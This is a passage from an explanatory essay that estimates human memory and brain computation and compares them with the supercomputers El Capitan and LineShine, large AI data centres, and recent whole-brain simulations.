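People who only have to look and remember are about as slow, so fingers aren't the main limit. In Speed Cards, a memory sport, the 2018 record holder studied a shuffled deck for 12.74 seconds and recalled its order after five minutes. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, so this is 17.7 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits is 1,467 in five minutes, or only 4.9 bits per second.

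At 10 bits per second, a person who lived for 100 years and never slept or forgot anything would acquire 3.2 × 10^10 bits, just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at the pace of a Speed Cards champion, but the champion's actual rate would give 7 gigabytes. A more ordinary life of 70 years, with 16 waking hours a day, gives 1.8 gigabytes at 10 bits per second. These are all upper limits, since hardly anyone spends a whole day memorising at full speed. Landauer's estimate of two bits per second is lower partly because he counted only what people still knew at a later test.

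### Objections to the measurements

The number of bits in an action depends on how finely you describe it. A keystroke contains far more than one bit if you record its timing to the nearest millisecond and how hard the finger came down. Zheng and Meister reply that the task determines which differences count. In typing, the choice of key changes the text but a millisecond's delay doesn't, so they treat the timing as noise. This rule is sensible, but it means the result measures success at the task rather than everything the brain is doing. *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts earlier doubts of this kind. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was uneasy about its arbitrary use in other fields, and Cronbach argued against applying it indiscriminately to psychology.

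Another objection is that Zheng and Meister could include only activities with a clear standard of success, which leaves out dancing, for example. Even among the activities they included, the rates vary about tenfold. Reading is measured at 28 to 45 bits per second, and recognising objects in a brief glimpse at 30 to 50. They answer that such differences hardly matter next to the 100-million-fold gap they want to explain between what the senses take in and what behaviour uses. The differences also matter little for storage, because even at 50 bits per second, a century without sleep would bring in only 20 gigabytes.

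Photographic memory would be a more serious counterexample if it existed. Zheng and Meister point out that anyone who had it should win every memory contest, yet the champions memorise at close to 10 bits per second. One scientific report describes a person who apparently memorised images of 10,000 random dots after viewing each for two minutes, a rate of 83 bits per second, but no later report has supported it.

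The hardest objection to answer is that people may absorb a great deal without being aware of it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but said unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired to match. In normal surroundings, edges point in all directions across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Learning that narrower range takes log2(180/40), or about two bits. Other general features of natural scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take only a few bits to learn, because they are much the same everywhere in the visual field.

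This reply is convincing for such general features, but less so for unconscious learning as a whole. People also learn thousands of faces, voices and places, often without trying, and a few bits couldn't describe those. Zheng and Meister's stronger argument is that nobody has proposed a convincing way for large amounts of information to enter the brain without passing through perception.

### Why the synapse count is so much higher

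Zheng and Meister multiply 10^14 synapses by 5 bits each to make their own estimate of synaptic storage, which they round to 50 terabytes. With the higher synapse counts from AI Impacts, 4 gigabytes of memories is one bit for every 6,000 to 10,000 synapses. To fill those synapses at 4.7 bits each within 100 years, a person would have to store 270,000 to 480,000 bits every second, day and night. The senses deliver more than that, but there is no evidence that the brain stores information at anything close to that rate.

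Limits on retrieval explain part of the gap, but the Hopfield model's 3 to 6 terabytes are still about a thousand times 4 gigabytes. Redundancy could account for much of the rest. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has plenty of room for wasteful storage, but they also write that there is very little evidence of duplicate neurons. These can both be true, because storage can be redundant without duplicate neurons if the brain spreads each memory over many different neurons and each neuron takes part in many memories.

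Data can also take up more space than is needed to describe it. A one-terabyte disk filled with a million copies of the same one-megabyte file holds only a megabyte of information. The brain has a lot of similar repetition. The retina's millions of neurons come in only about 100 types, and neurons of the same type connect in similar ways across the whole visual field. The genome, which guides this wiring, can hold at most 0.8 gigabytes. Counting synapses treats every connection as independent, although a fairly short set of instructions can determine many of them.

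Learning also compresses incoming information. A reader who knows English needs only about one bit per character because they can fill in the rest from what they already know. Jiang (2026) makes a similar point about conversation in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, where a few words can call up a lot of knowledge that both speakers share. A child who can't yet predict the next word gets more new information from the same sentence, so assuming one bit per character at every age understates early learning.

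Many synapses are also used for things that memory tests hardly measure. Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure how much people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle. Jiang gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. Choosing which face to turn takes a few bits, but turning it takes precise control of grip, muscles and joints, which isn't counted in the 10 bits per second. People learn this control through practice and the brain has to store it, but nobody has measured how many bits that takes.

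Tests may also miss memories that people have. Dudai (1997), in *How Big Is Human Memory, or on Being Just Useful Enough*, asks how researchers can be sure they measure "memory capacity and not merely the occasional ability to tap it". The study of school Spanish supports this concern, because how much people seemed to remember depended on whether they had to recall an answer or only recognise it. But missed memories can't explain the whole gap, because Zheng and Meister's ceiling is based on how much information people take in. It would apply even to memories that no test could reach, unless people take in far more unconsciously.

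Finally, long-lasting memories may not be stored in synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, gives several reasons for doubt. For instance, most spines in the hippocampus last only about two weeks, and fruit-fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses are dismantled during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that memories are instead stored in the machinery that reads genes, but acknowledges that this is speculative. If something like this is true, counting synapses would not measure the capacity for long-lasting memory, but the results of memory tests would be unaffected.

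In 1988 Merkle took Landauer's small total as a hopeful sign for AI, and suggested that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if only someone knew how to organise it. The total doesn't justify that conclusion, because it leaves out most of what a brain needs for seeing and moving. It does show that the facts and events a person remembers need little storage. A phone with 128 gigabytes could hold Landauer's 370 megabytes more than 300 times.

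The estimates differ so widely mainly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues | 5.6 kilobytes | Codes that would explain the scores for 2,500 pictures on the same day |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.5 megabytes | An adult's knowledge of English |
| Landauer | 10^9 bits, or about 125 megabytes | What memory tests can detect, extended to a lifetime |
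| Zheng and Meister | Under 4 gigabytes | The most that could enter in 100 years at 10 bits per second |
| Attractor-network models | 3 to 80 terabytes | What a simplified network with as many synapses as a brain could retrieve |
| AI Impacts | 10 to 100 terabytes | Synapses, at an assumed one byte each |
| Karbowski and Urban, extrapolated | 45 to 120 terabytes | Spine sizes that stand out from molecular noise |
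| Bartol and colleagues, extrapolated | 110 to 190 terabytes | Distinguishable synapse strengths, based on rats |
| Reber | 2,500 terabytes | Nothing measured; an appeal to combinations of neurons |
| Von Neumann | 12.5 million terabytes | All nerve impulses in a lifetime, whether or not the brain keeps a record of them |

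## El Capitan and the largest AI data centres against one brain

A computer's capacity is easier to measure than a brain's because its hardware is known. El Capitan's working memory could store the information in the synapses of 33 to 56 brains, at 4.7 bits per synapse. It computes as fast as about 1,800 brains, according to the most thorough estimate of the brain's computation, but the figure could be as low as 18 or as high as 180,000. The largest AI data centres have tens of times El Capitan's capacity, but they run many copies of a model at once, so a single brain is a poor comparison.

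### El Capitan and LineShine

El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan*, the machine simulates the weapons so that the government can judge their safety and reliability without exploding any. *Scaling El Capitan* (2025), a set of slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists better physics, finer detail in three dimensions, and large ensembles of simulations as uses for the extra speed. In an ensemble, physicists run the same simulation many times with slightly different inputs to see how uncertain the result is. The slides also mention AI training. El Capitan has a smaller sibling, Tuolumne, for unclassified science.

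Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine around one type of chip, the AMD MI300A. It combines ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor, or GPU, which does thousands of simple calculations in parallel. Both parts share 128 gigabytes of memory. Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, counts 45,056 of these chips in November 2025, arranged in 11,264 nodes of four chips each. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 11,520 nodes in its specifications. The working memory therefore comes to 6.2 or 6.3 petabytes. (The figure of 6.1 petabytes given earlier matches the 11,136 nodes that El Capitan had when it first ran.)

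El Capitan's disks hold far more. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Using El Capitan Systems* describes the main disk system, Merced, as the largest the laboratory's computing centre has ever had. It holds 359 pebibytes, or 404 petabytes in the decimal units used here. The standard allowance for one user is 100 terabytes, about as much as a brain stores on the common estimate of one byte per synapse.

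El Capitan entered the TOP500 list in November 2024 with a Linpack speed of 1.742 exaflop/s. A year later the laboratory measured it again and got 1.809 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025). Lockwood thinks the later run included one more cabinet of chips. The later result is about 64% of the machine's theoretical 64-bit peak of 2.82 exaflop/s.

El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflop/s on the mixed-precision test, nine times its score on the 64-bit test. In the mixed-precision test, the machine first solves the equations roughly, using numbers with fewer bits, and then corrects the solution until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. Most of the operations use the shorter numbers, so the machine can do them faster.

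China's LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500 list since June 2026, with 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack. It is the first Chinese machine in first place since 2017. TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the top ten was unchanged.

LineShine has only CPUs and no GPUs, so it gains much less speed from low precision than a machine with GPUs would. According to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), its mixed-precision score is 7.92 exaflop/s, only 3.6 times its Linpack speed. It also draws more power than El Capitan, 42.2 megawatts against 29.7, and does fewer Linpack operations per second for each watt, 52 billion against 61 billion.

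### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

The brain's speed is much harder to estimate. Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), is an estimate of the speed a computer would need to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, such as reading a description of a difficult software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The computer only has to produce the same results, so it doesn't have to work like a brain or be conscious. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods of estimation.

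The method he trusts most, which he calls mechanistic, counts the signals that neurons send one another. The reasoning is that whatever happens inside a neuron can affect a task only by changing the signals that the neuron sends out. A program that reproduced those signals could leave out most of the cell's chemistry. For signals at synapses, the calculation is:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

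Carlsmith uses ranges of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17.

The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, some of which assumed 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith bases the lower rate mainly on the energy that spikes consume. He cites a calculation by Lennie that found an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

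The low value of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike just adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. A computer can imitate this with a single addition. The high value of 100 FLOP allows for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds, which one researcher estimated would take 40 FLOP to model.

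Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing when it fires. For about 10^11 neurons, this again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A simple model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents in a neuron, takes about a million. The compute needed for learning is less certain, but Carlsmith thinks it plausibly fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow. He makes a similar argument about other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells.

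The functional method estimates the computing power a machine needs to roughly match one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Open Philanthropy's summary uses vision as an example. A 2019-era image classifier needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. If matching human accuracy would take 100 times as much, and the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his own inputs to this calculation "very made-up", and other choices give 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Estimates that scale up from the retina vary even more, from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

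The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. (It is named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, not Thomas Landauer, who estimated human memory.) At body temperature, 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erases eight bits, an ideal computer could do at most about 10^21 FLOP/s on that power. Matching a brain might still take more, because in theory a system can compute while erasing very few bits. But several of the experts were confident that the brain does far less than 10^21 FLOP/s.

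The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts counted each spike crossing a synapse as one step along a network, and estimated 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second for the brain. Eight top supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second. A brain with the same ratio would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this estimate and gives it little weight.

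His central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is therefore a judgement, and it falls near the middle of the mechanistic range. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The most basic problem is that nobody knows which details of a neuron matter. Researchers cannot record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain, and for most circuits they don't know what task the neuron helps perform. Better recordings might not be enough. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulation of an old microprocessor. They could observe and alter everything in it, yet the methods did not meaningfully explain how it processed information.

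Some evidence suggests a much higher number. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate one neuron of the cortex, and simulating a whole brain this way would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. The network was very accurate, but it imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron rather than a living one. It may also have used far more computation than necessary, since the researchers were aiming for accuracy rather than trying to minimise computation.

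Counting only spikes could also make the estimate too low. A typical synapse receives a spike once every one to ten seconds, and Carlsmith counts no computation between spikes. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond, as some brain simulations do, would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, before counting the FLOP in each update. Carlsmith regards this extra computation as an engineering problem rather than a requirement of the task, which seems reasonable, but it does affect what an actual machine can run.

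There are also reasons to expect a lower number. Many neurons may duplicate one another's work, so a program may not need to model each one. Evolution had to build the brain out of cells, with limited energy, and could not start again with a better design. Carlsmith finds these arguments stronger than the ones for a higher number. It is also easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that less would fail.

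Other published estimates don't offer much independent support. Carlsmith lists about ten that multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate, with results from 10^12 to 10^17. They differ mostly in their inputs, so if the method is wrong, they are all wrong. The experts Carlsmith consulted were not a representative sample, and he suspects they leaned towards low estimates.

### El Capitan measured in brains

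El Capitan's Linpack speed equals that of 18 to 180,000 brains across Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and 1,800 brains at his central figure. If a brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s, matching it would take more than 550 El Capitans.

The storage figures are closer together, at least for estimates based on measured synapses. At 0.11 to 0.19 petabytes per brain, the working memory has the capacity of 33 to 56 brains, and the disks have the capacity of 2,100 to 3,700. If we count only the information a person could take in over 100 years, which is at most 4 gigabytes, the working memory could hold 1.5 million lifetimes' worth.

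El Capitan matches far more brains in speed than in memory. If both central estimates were right and the software existed, it could hold only a few dozen different brains at once, but could run each at 30 to 55 times its natural speed. Quoting the speed figure of 1,800 without the memory figure makes it sound as if the machine could stand in for 1,800 separate people.

Power is the one quantity measured in the same unit for both the brain and the machine. El Capitan draws 29.7 megawatts while running Linpack, nearly 1.5 million times a brain's 20 watts. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years, and El Capitan uses that much in seven minutes.

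How El Capitan's efficiency compares with the brain's depends on one's estimate of how much computing the brain does. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, El Capitan uses about 16 kilowatts to match it on Linpack, or 820 times the brain's own power use. The ratio falls to 8 at 10^13 FLOP/s and rises to 82,000 at 10^17. The brain is more efficient at all three estimates, partly because Linpack requires 64-bit numbers, which a brain doesn't appear to need.

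### Why a synaptic event is not a 64-bit operation

Bartol and colleagues could distinguish 26 synapse strengths, which is less than two significant digits of precision, compared with about 16 for a 64-bit number. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be precise enough to imitate a spike's effect at a synapse. Counting one 64-bit operation as one synaptic event therefore understates the computer's capacity, because the operation is more precise than the brain's task would require. At mixed precision, El Capitan would equal 16,700 brains instead of 1,800.

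A synaptic event also includes things that a FLOP does not. The synapse stores its own strength, so nothing has to fetch it, whereas a FLOP counts only the arithmetic and not the work of bringing the numbers to the processor. The event's effect also depends on timing, because two spikes that arrive together can make a neuron fire when the same two spikes half a second apart would not. The event may also change the synapse's strength.

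Fetching those numbers from memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Each MI300A can read at most 5.3 terabytes per second, so the whole machine can read about 240 petabytes per second. If every synaptic event means reading one byte, a brain with 10^13 to 10^15 events per second needs 0.01 to 1 petabyte per second. By this measure of memory bandwidth, El Capitan equals 240 to 24,000 brains.

But the chip's cache, a small fast store next to the processor, moves data in blocks of 128 bytes. In the worst case, where each byte the program needs is in a different block, the chip wastes 127 of every 128 bytes it moves, and the total drops to between 2 and 190 brains. A good program would avoid much of this waste by keeping each neuron's synapses together, so how well a program arranges its data could matter as much as the speed of the processor.

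The HPCG test, which spends most of its time fetching data, supports the same conclusion. El Capitan's score on it is equivalent to only 17 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. But HPCG isn't a model of a brain, so this figure is no more correct than the figure of 1,800 brains.

### The largest AI sites

El Capitan is small next to the data centres that AI companies use. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and training, lists Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic uses it. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

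These numbers are estimates, because most owners don't publish what they have installed. Epoch AI examines satellite images, building permits and company statements, and often estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle that means roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so Colossus 2 could easily be the larger site.

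Computing capacity can be inferred even less directly from satellite images. Epoch AI usually estimates it from a site's power and the efficiency of the chips the company is known to use, then expresses it in H100 equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. Epoch AI converts at 8 bits, where the H100 is twice as fast, but other AI chips usually speed up by about the same factor, so using 8 bits instead of 16 changes the number of equivalents little.

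Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle reached 690,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026. It projected 820,000 for the site from late June and 1.1 million for Colossus 2 from July. Colossus 2 thus leads on computing while New Carlisle leads on power, which is possible because some chips do more computing per watt. For the record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 about 80% of the time, and the dates to be within three months.

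The capacity of the largest site rose from 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the record grows 3.3 times a year, doubling every seven months. This trend is based on only about ten uncertain record-setting points. When Epoch AI varied the points at random within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling time of 10 to 5 months. Epoch AI expects no site to be clearly larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, two sites of about 3.5 million H100 equivalents or more would bring the record back to the trend.

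At 820,000 H100 equivalents, New Carlisle has a 16-bit peak of about 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The table converts this and the supercomputers' speeds into brains:

| Machine and measure | FLOP/s | Brains at 10^17 FLOP/s each | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, HPCG | 1.7 × 10^16 | 0.17 | 17 | 1,700 |
| El Capitan, Linpack | 1.8 × 10^18 | 18 | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| LineShine, Linpack | 2.2 × 10^18 | 22 | 2,200 | 220,000 |
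| LineShine, mixed precision | 7.9 × 10^18 | 79 | 7,900 | 790,000 |
| El Capitan, mixed precision | 1.7 × 10^19 | 170 | 17,000 | 1.7 million |
| New Carlisle, 16-bit peak | 8.1 × 10^20 | 8,100 | 810,000 | 81 million |

The last row gives a theoretical peak, which favours it over the supercomputers, whose figures are measured speeds. Comparing peaks is fairer. Lawrence Livermore lists El Capitan's 16-bit peak as 18.2 exaflop/s, equal to about 18,000 H100s. AMD's specification for the MI300A, the chip El Capitan uses, implies a peak about two and a half times higher, equal to about 45,000 H100s. New Carlisle would then have 18 to 45 times El Capitan's capacity. The ratio of their electrical power, about 35, falls within that range.

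New Carlisle's IT power is equal to that of 52 million brains. Per unit of computing, though, it is much closer to the brain than El Capitan is. It has about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, or 63 times a brain's power for 10^15 FLOP/s. If a brain's work takes only 10^13 FLOP/s, the chips would need about 13 watts for it, less than the brain itself. At 10^17 they would need 6,300 times the brain's power. The usual statement that brains are vastly more efficient than AI hardware is probably true, but it depends on an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. (Cooling would add perhaps a fifth to the site's figure, and chips rarely run at their peak, so the real ratios are somewhat worse for the machine.)

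### Many copies of a model

An AI data centre usually works on more than one problem at a time. Epoch AI notes that a data centre can run many jobs in parallel or divide its chips among different users. When people use a finished model, the data centre runs many identical copies of it, each on a small group of chips.

Based on its published memory, El Capitan could hold one copy of a two-terabyte model with a trillion parameters on 16 chips, or four nodes, with a little room left for the text the model is working on. The whole machine could hold about 2,800 copies. If each copy needed 32 H100 equivalents at New Carlisle, the site could run more than 25,000.

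Each copy can also serve many people at once. To produce one piece of text, a word or part of a word, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses. With a trillion parameters in use, that is 2 × 10^12 FLOP per piece. A conversation at 50 pieces a second, faster than anyone reads, takes 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece, so they need less. At its peak speed, New Carlisle could run about eight million such conversations at once.

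A single brain is therefore better compared with a single conversation than with the whole site. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the hardware handling one conversation has roughly the computing power of a brain, or less. The whole site is better compared with a large workforce, except in how much it knows. Eight million people know far more between them than any one of them does, because each has learned different things. Copies of a model all have the same parameters, so 25,000 copies store no more than one, apart from the text each is handling at the moment.

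Extra copies let a site do more tasks at once. They speed up or improve a single task only if someone can split it into parts, or if it is worth trying many times and keeping the best attempt. Running 25,000 copies doesn't make a proof go 25,000 times faster if every step depends on the one before.

Training is the main exception, since a company can use a large part of a site to train one model for weeks or months. But training is closer to a lifetime of learning than to a moment of thought, so a brain's operations per second are the wrong measure here too.

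### What the two kinds of machine do

El Capitan and the AI sites use similar hardware. Lawrence Livermore's slides describe El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, as optimised for AI workloads. Eagle, a system in Microsoft's cloud that ranks seventh on the TOP500 list, runs on Nvidia H100s, the chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit for measuring AI sites. The giant AI sites are absent from the top ten, although several have many times more chips than El Capitan.

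The work is very different. A weapons simulation divides an object into small cells and uses equations that physicists wrote into the program to calculate how pressure, temperature and movement change in each cell from one instant to the next. Each step starts from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can grow, and the calculation often needs 64-bit precision to limit them. The output is a prediction about one physical object.

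An AI data centre mostly multiplies large tables of parameters by numbers that represent text or images. Rounding errors tend to cancel out over so many multiplications, so 16 or 8 bits per number are usually enough. The parameters come from training rather than from a programmer, and the same set can translate a letter, correct a program or answer a question about history.

If the laboratory copied a trained language model onto four of El Capitan's 11,264 nodes, the machine could hold a conversation and write software, which its physics programs cannot do. Its memory, Linpack score, power supply and the number of brains it supposedly equals would not change. AI data centres would not take on El Capitan's physics work as well, because many AI chips are designed with less speed at 64 bits so that they can be faster at low precision. New Carlisle might do that work badly despite its much larger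 number of FLOP/s.

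## Simulating brains on supercomputers

Simulating a brain is a direct way to test whether brain-sized hardware is enough to produce a brain's abilities. In 2026 a team used LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, to run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. The network produced something like the activity of a resting brain, but it could not see, speak or learn. Its individual connections were random, because nobody has mapped those in a real human brain. Missing data is also the main obstacle to accurately simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has so few neurons that an ordinary laptop can simulate them all.

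### One step of a simulation

Most large simulations use a simple model neuron called "leaky integrate-and-fire". It works like an electrical circuit that charges up when input arrives and slowly leaks the charge away. The program divides time into short steps, 0.1 milliseconds each in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics in macaque visual cortical areas*. At each step it does three things:

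1. It moves every neuron's voltage slightly back towards its resting level and adds any input that has just arrived.
2. It checks whether the voltage has crossed a threshold. If so, it records a spike and resets the voltage.
3. It looks up the synapses of every neuron that spiked and schedules an input to each receiving neuron. The synapse's strength sets the size of the input, and the length of the connection sets the delay.

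In its simplest form, the voltage calculation is:

*V*(new) = *V*(rest) + [*V*(old) − *V*(rest)] × e^(−Δ*t*/τ) + input

Δ*t* is the length of the step, and τ sets the speed of the leak. If τ is 10 milliseconds, the leak moves the voltage about 1% of the way back to rest in each 0.1-millisecond step. Simulating one second of brain activity takes 10,000 of these steps.

This takes little arithmetic. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives a figure of 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron for each simulated millisecond. For 86 billion neurons, that is 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP per simulated second, less than 0.2% of what LineShine performs in a second on Linpack. Handling the spikes at 100 trillion synapses would add a comparable amount if each synapse received about one spike per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, LineShine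 could run hundreds of such networks in real time.

### Why memory and communication run out first

Simulating a synapse takes far more memory than storing its strength alone. In a 2013 simulation on Japan's K computer, each synapse between excitatory neurons took up 24 bytes, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). That is 192 bits, about 40 times the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues measured, because a program also has to store such things as which neuron the synapse leads to and how long the signal takes. At 24 bytes each, the synapses of a human brain would fill 4.3 to 7.7 petabytes. El Capitan's working memory could hold the synapse strengths of 33 to 56 brains, but the full 24-byte synapses of only about one.

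The LineShine team ran into the same limit. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that their human-sized network needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. The team also tested a way to avoid storing synapses. Whenever a neuron fires, the program recalculates its synapses from a random-number formula that gives the same result every time. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on 144 nodes. But recalculating synapses works only because they are random and never change. If they changed with experience, the program would have to store the changes.

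Communication is the other bottleneck. A neuron's targets are spread over many processors, so its spikes must travel through the network that links them. The average message in the LineShine simulation was only 357 bytes, but the links reach full speed with messages of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages going the same way. They also used the natural delays in the brain's wiring to send spikes that weren't due yet while the processors did other work. These changes made the program 59% to 262% faster than the standard method.

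Even so, the program ran at 24.4 petaflop/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the links between processors, rather than processing speed, are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

### The largest simulations

The 2013 simulation on the K computer had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of the brain's network by RIKEN's estimate. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The team connected the neurons at random and did not expect to learn anything about the brain, since the purpose was to test the software and the machine. The team's leader, Markus Diesmann, predicted that exascale computers would be able to simulate a whole brain at the level of single neurons and synapses, and hoped to have such computers within a decade. His forecast was good for the size of network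 the hardware could run, but it did not cover where the data for a realistic network would come from.

Diesmann now leads a project to simulate the human cerebral cortex on JUPITER, an exascale machine in Germany. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that the team has shown that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons could run on it, but this was an extrapolation. The largest network run in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian machine Leonardo. To estimate the memory that larger networks would need, the researchers had four processes build their share of a network without running it. This is a sensible way to estimate memory, but it can't show how fast the full network would run.

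Golosio and colleagues also sped up an existing model of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons. An earlier version took about 12 minutes to simulate each second of activity on the supercomputer JUQUEEN. Theirs takes about 15 seconds on 32 GPUs. They checked that its firing statistics were compatible with the earlier version's, so the model became nearly 50 times faster without gaining any new ability.

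Other teams have used better computers to add detail instead. In 2025, researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a mouse's whole cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The cortex has only about 9 million neurons, but the model divides each one into a tree of compartments and tracks the flow of charged particles through them. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), a blog post, reports that each second of activity took about 32 seconds to simulate.

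The extra detail requires much more computation. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s for the Fugaku program, or about 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per neuron for each simulated second. This is roughly a million times the computation needed for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. If all 86 billion neurons in a human brain needed as much, a real-time simulation would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is more than the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers unlikely to be necessary for matching a brain's abilities. The hardware needed to copy a brain therefore depends mostly on how much of the biology the copy has to include, which nobody knows yet.

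| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |
| Human-sized cerebellum, 2021 | K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Nearly 10 minutes |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 seconds |
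| Human-sized brain, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not stated |

### What the teams measured and what they assumed

The LineShine network is based on coarse scans of real brains. Feng and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to divide the brain into about 20,000 blocks, and gave each block a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They set the probability of connections between blocks using a second kind of scan, which traces bundles of nerve fibres. A block of cortex contains nearly 900,000 neurons on average, and the scans can't show which of them connect to which. The program chose individual connections at random and drew their strengths and delays from bell curves.

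The team also left out plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning, because there was too little evidence to model it across the whole brain. They simulated a resting brain in normal and epileptic conditions. In a sample of 5,638 neurons, firing was steadier in the normal version and more clustered in the epileptic one. This could be useful for studying disease, but simulating resting activity doesn't show that the model can perform any task.

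The mouse simulation also showed a resting brain, according to the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations*. Anton Arkhipov, one of its developers, told GeekWire that getting such a simulation to run doesn't make it "complete or accurate". He said the result was about technical feasibility, and that realistic simulations would need much more experimental data.

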